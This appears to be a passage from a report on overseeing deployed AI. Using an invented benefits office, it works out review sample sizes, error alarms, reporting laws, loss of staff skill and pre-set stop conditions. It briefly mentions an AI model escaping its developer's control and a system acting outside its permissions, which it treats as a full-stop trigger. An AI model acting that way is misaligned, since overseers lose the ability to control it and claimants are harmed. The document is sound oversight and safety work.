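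Shuchi Talati told SRM360 that it was better for the company to release its principles than not to, but she was not sure how much difference this made. Gruener, whose non-profit plans its research around sulphate, proposes that independent parties agree on the criteria for each stage before that stage begins. Publishing the raw data would help regardless of the material used.

Good measurement also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *From Particles to Policy* gives the example of the treaty banning nuclear tests. Its network of more than 300 stations detected all six North Korean tests, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

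### How long before an office notices that errors have doubled?

Suppose that the invented benefits office makes a serious error in 0.1% of claims, and that an update to its AI raises this to 0.2%. Reviewers check a random sample of decisions before and after the update. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the number of cases they need in each period is

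n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The answer is about 23,500. At 100 reviews a day, that is 235 days for each period, or about eleven months in an office that works five days a week. The office handles 1,000 claims a day, so by the end of the second period it has made about 235 serious errors that it would not have made before the update.

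By the time the office can prove that the AI has got worse, it may be much less able to switch the system off. No published study measures how fast an office comes to depend on AI, so the estimates here rest on assumptions. In the earlier example, staff capacity fell from 900 claims a day to 300 over eight years. At that pace, it falls to about 832 during the eleven months, which cuts the buffer period from 21 days to 12.5. If capacity fell by a fifth in three months, as unaided detection did in the disputed Polish colonoscopy study, the buffer would shrink to about a week in that time, and reviewers would have checked less than a third of the cases they needed.

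Reviewers can shorten the wait by checking more cases or by looking where errors are common.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each period | Days at 100 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 235 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,800 | 78 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 | 29 |
| 1% to 2%, among high-risk claims only | 2,300 | 23 |

The last row is the most useful. If serious errors are ten times as common among, say, claims from people about to lose their homes, the office can detect a doubling in the error rate in about a month by sampling only those claims. It still needs to review some claims at random, because a new kind of error may appear where nobody expected it.

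The office needs the long comparison to detect slow failures and a simple alarm to detect sudden ones. The alarm should go off when reviewers find ten or more serious errors in 30 days. This works better than running the comparison every month and acting on the first positive result, because with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one. At the normal error rate, reviewers should find about three serious errors in 30 days, and the probability of finding ten or more by chance is about 0.1%. If the rate jumps to 0.5%, the alarm goes off within the first 30 days 93% of the time, but if the rate only doubles, it goes off just 8% of the time.

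Reviewers should also avoid relying on a number that managers use as a target when adjusting the system. For example, if an office adjusts its AI to keep approving 70% of claims, the approval rate will stay at 70% even when the AI is refusing the wrong people.

### What reporting duties catch and miss

Several laws already require companies to report AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Providers of high-risk systems, which include those used to decide on public benefits, must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so an office needs to check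 which date now applies.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours. Twelve companies have published their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which lawmakers increasingly build into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

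These duties should lead to a report when a patient dies after an AI misreads a scan, or when a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone. They are much less likely to do so for the benefits office's extra errors. For a high-risk system, the EU reporting deadline starts when the provider finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. Each wrongful refusal looks like the kind of mistake the office has always made, and the link appears only in the statistics, which is also the problem with liability for droughts.

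Gradual losses produce no incident to report. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, in which someone accepts a wrong answer, from overdependence, in which people steadily hand over their own judgement and learning. They searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that overreliance had accounted for a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. Such a database can record a lawyer filing invented cases, but it misses overdependence such as many lawyers slowly forgetting how to search for cases.

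Loss of choice is equally hard to notice because it happens gradually. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which writers who used AI help produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. A claimant may find one year that no human officer is available, and a hospital may find that every supplier now uses the same underlying model.

Regulators could detect such changes by requiring regular figures as well as incident reports. Useful figures would include staff scores on tests taken without AI help, the share of people who asked for a human decision and got one, and the number of suppliers with independent models. These suggestions are inferences and don't come from any of the laws above.

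### Writing the stop conditions in advance

If people wait for harm before deciding how much is too much, they will argue about the limit while the harm continues. The think tank IFP recommends an if-then approach to automated AI research, in which analysts set thresholds beforehand and crossing one triggers incentives to move resources elsewhere. A deployer can also set limits in advance on a smaller scale, provided that someone can measure whether they have been crossed. Stardust's safety proposal, for example, would allow the particles to change the ozone layer by at most one Dobson unit, the standard measure of ozone, but Waxman and colleagues note that this is slightly below what current instruments can detect in ozone trends.

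The response should also depend on how much harm stopping would cause. Suppose the office's error rate has doubled and repairs will take 19 days. If the AI keeps running, it will make about 38 serious errors in that time. If the office switches it off and staff can handle only 300 claims a day, the backlog will grow to 13,300, which is 11,200 more than the office can tolerate. If one in a hundred of those late claims ends in an eviction, stopping will cause 112 serious harms. The office should therefore keep the AI running for most claims and give the riskiest 300 a day to staff. An office whose staff can handle 900 claims a day should switch the AI off, because its backlog would stay tolerable for all 19 days.

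A freeze is the mildest response. The system keeps running, but nobody updates it or gives it new kinds of work. The table lists suggested conditions for an office that starts with a staff capacity of 900 and a second supplier that can take over in ten days.

| Measure | Limit | Response | Who decides | Harm of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in random reviews | 10 in a 30-day block | Freeze, and return to the previous version if there is one | Duty manager, the same day | Small, since service continues |
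| Serious errors among high-risk claims | Double the earlier rate, after 2,300 cases | Reduction: staff take all high-risk claims | Outside reviewer, within five days | Slower decisions on routine claims |
| Claims that staff can handle without AI | Below 800 a day in a drill | Freeze, with more unaided work each week | Outside reviewer | Lower output |
| An intruder controls the system, or it acts outside its permissions | One confirmed case | Full stop, then the second supplier | Anyone on duty | Backlog for up to ten days, with urgent claims first |

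The response should take effect automatically unless the named person cancels it in writing and gives reasons. Otherwise a manager can prevent it by not holding a meeting. The conditions should also include a rule for restarting, such as a month of clean results on past cases. Without one, a freeze may last for years because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

An aerosol programme would need similar conditions, but above Parker and Irvine's 0.4°C threshold, operators would usually hold the injections steady or begin a phase-out. Some triggers are known in advance. *A Fate Worse Than Warming* points out, for example, that after a large volcanic eruption operators might have to cut back within weeks and perhaps release more particles in the opposite hemisphere. Governments are unlikely to negotiate such a change in a few weeks, so they would have to agree on it before the first flight.
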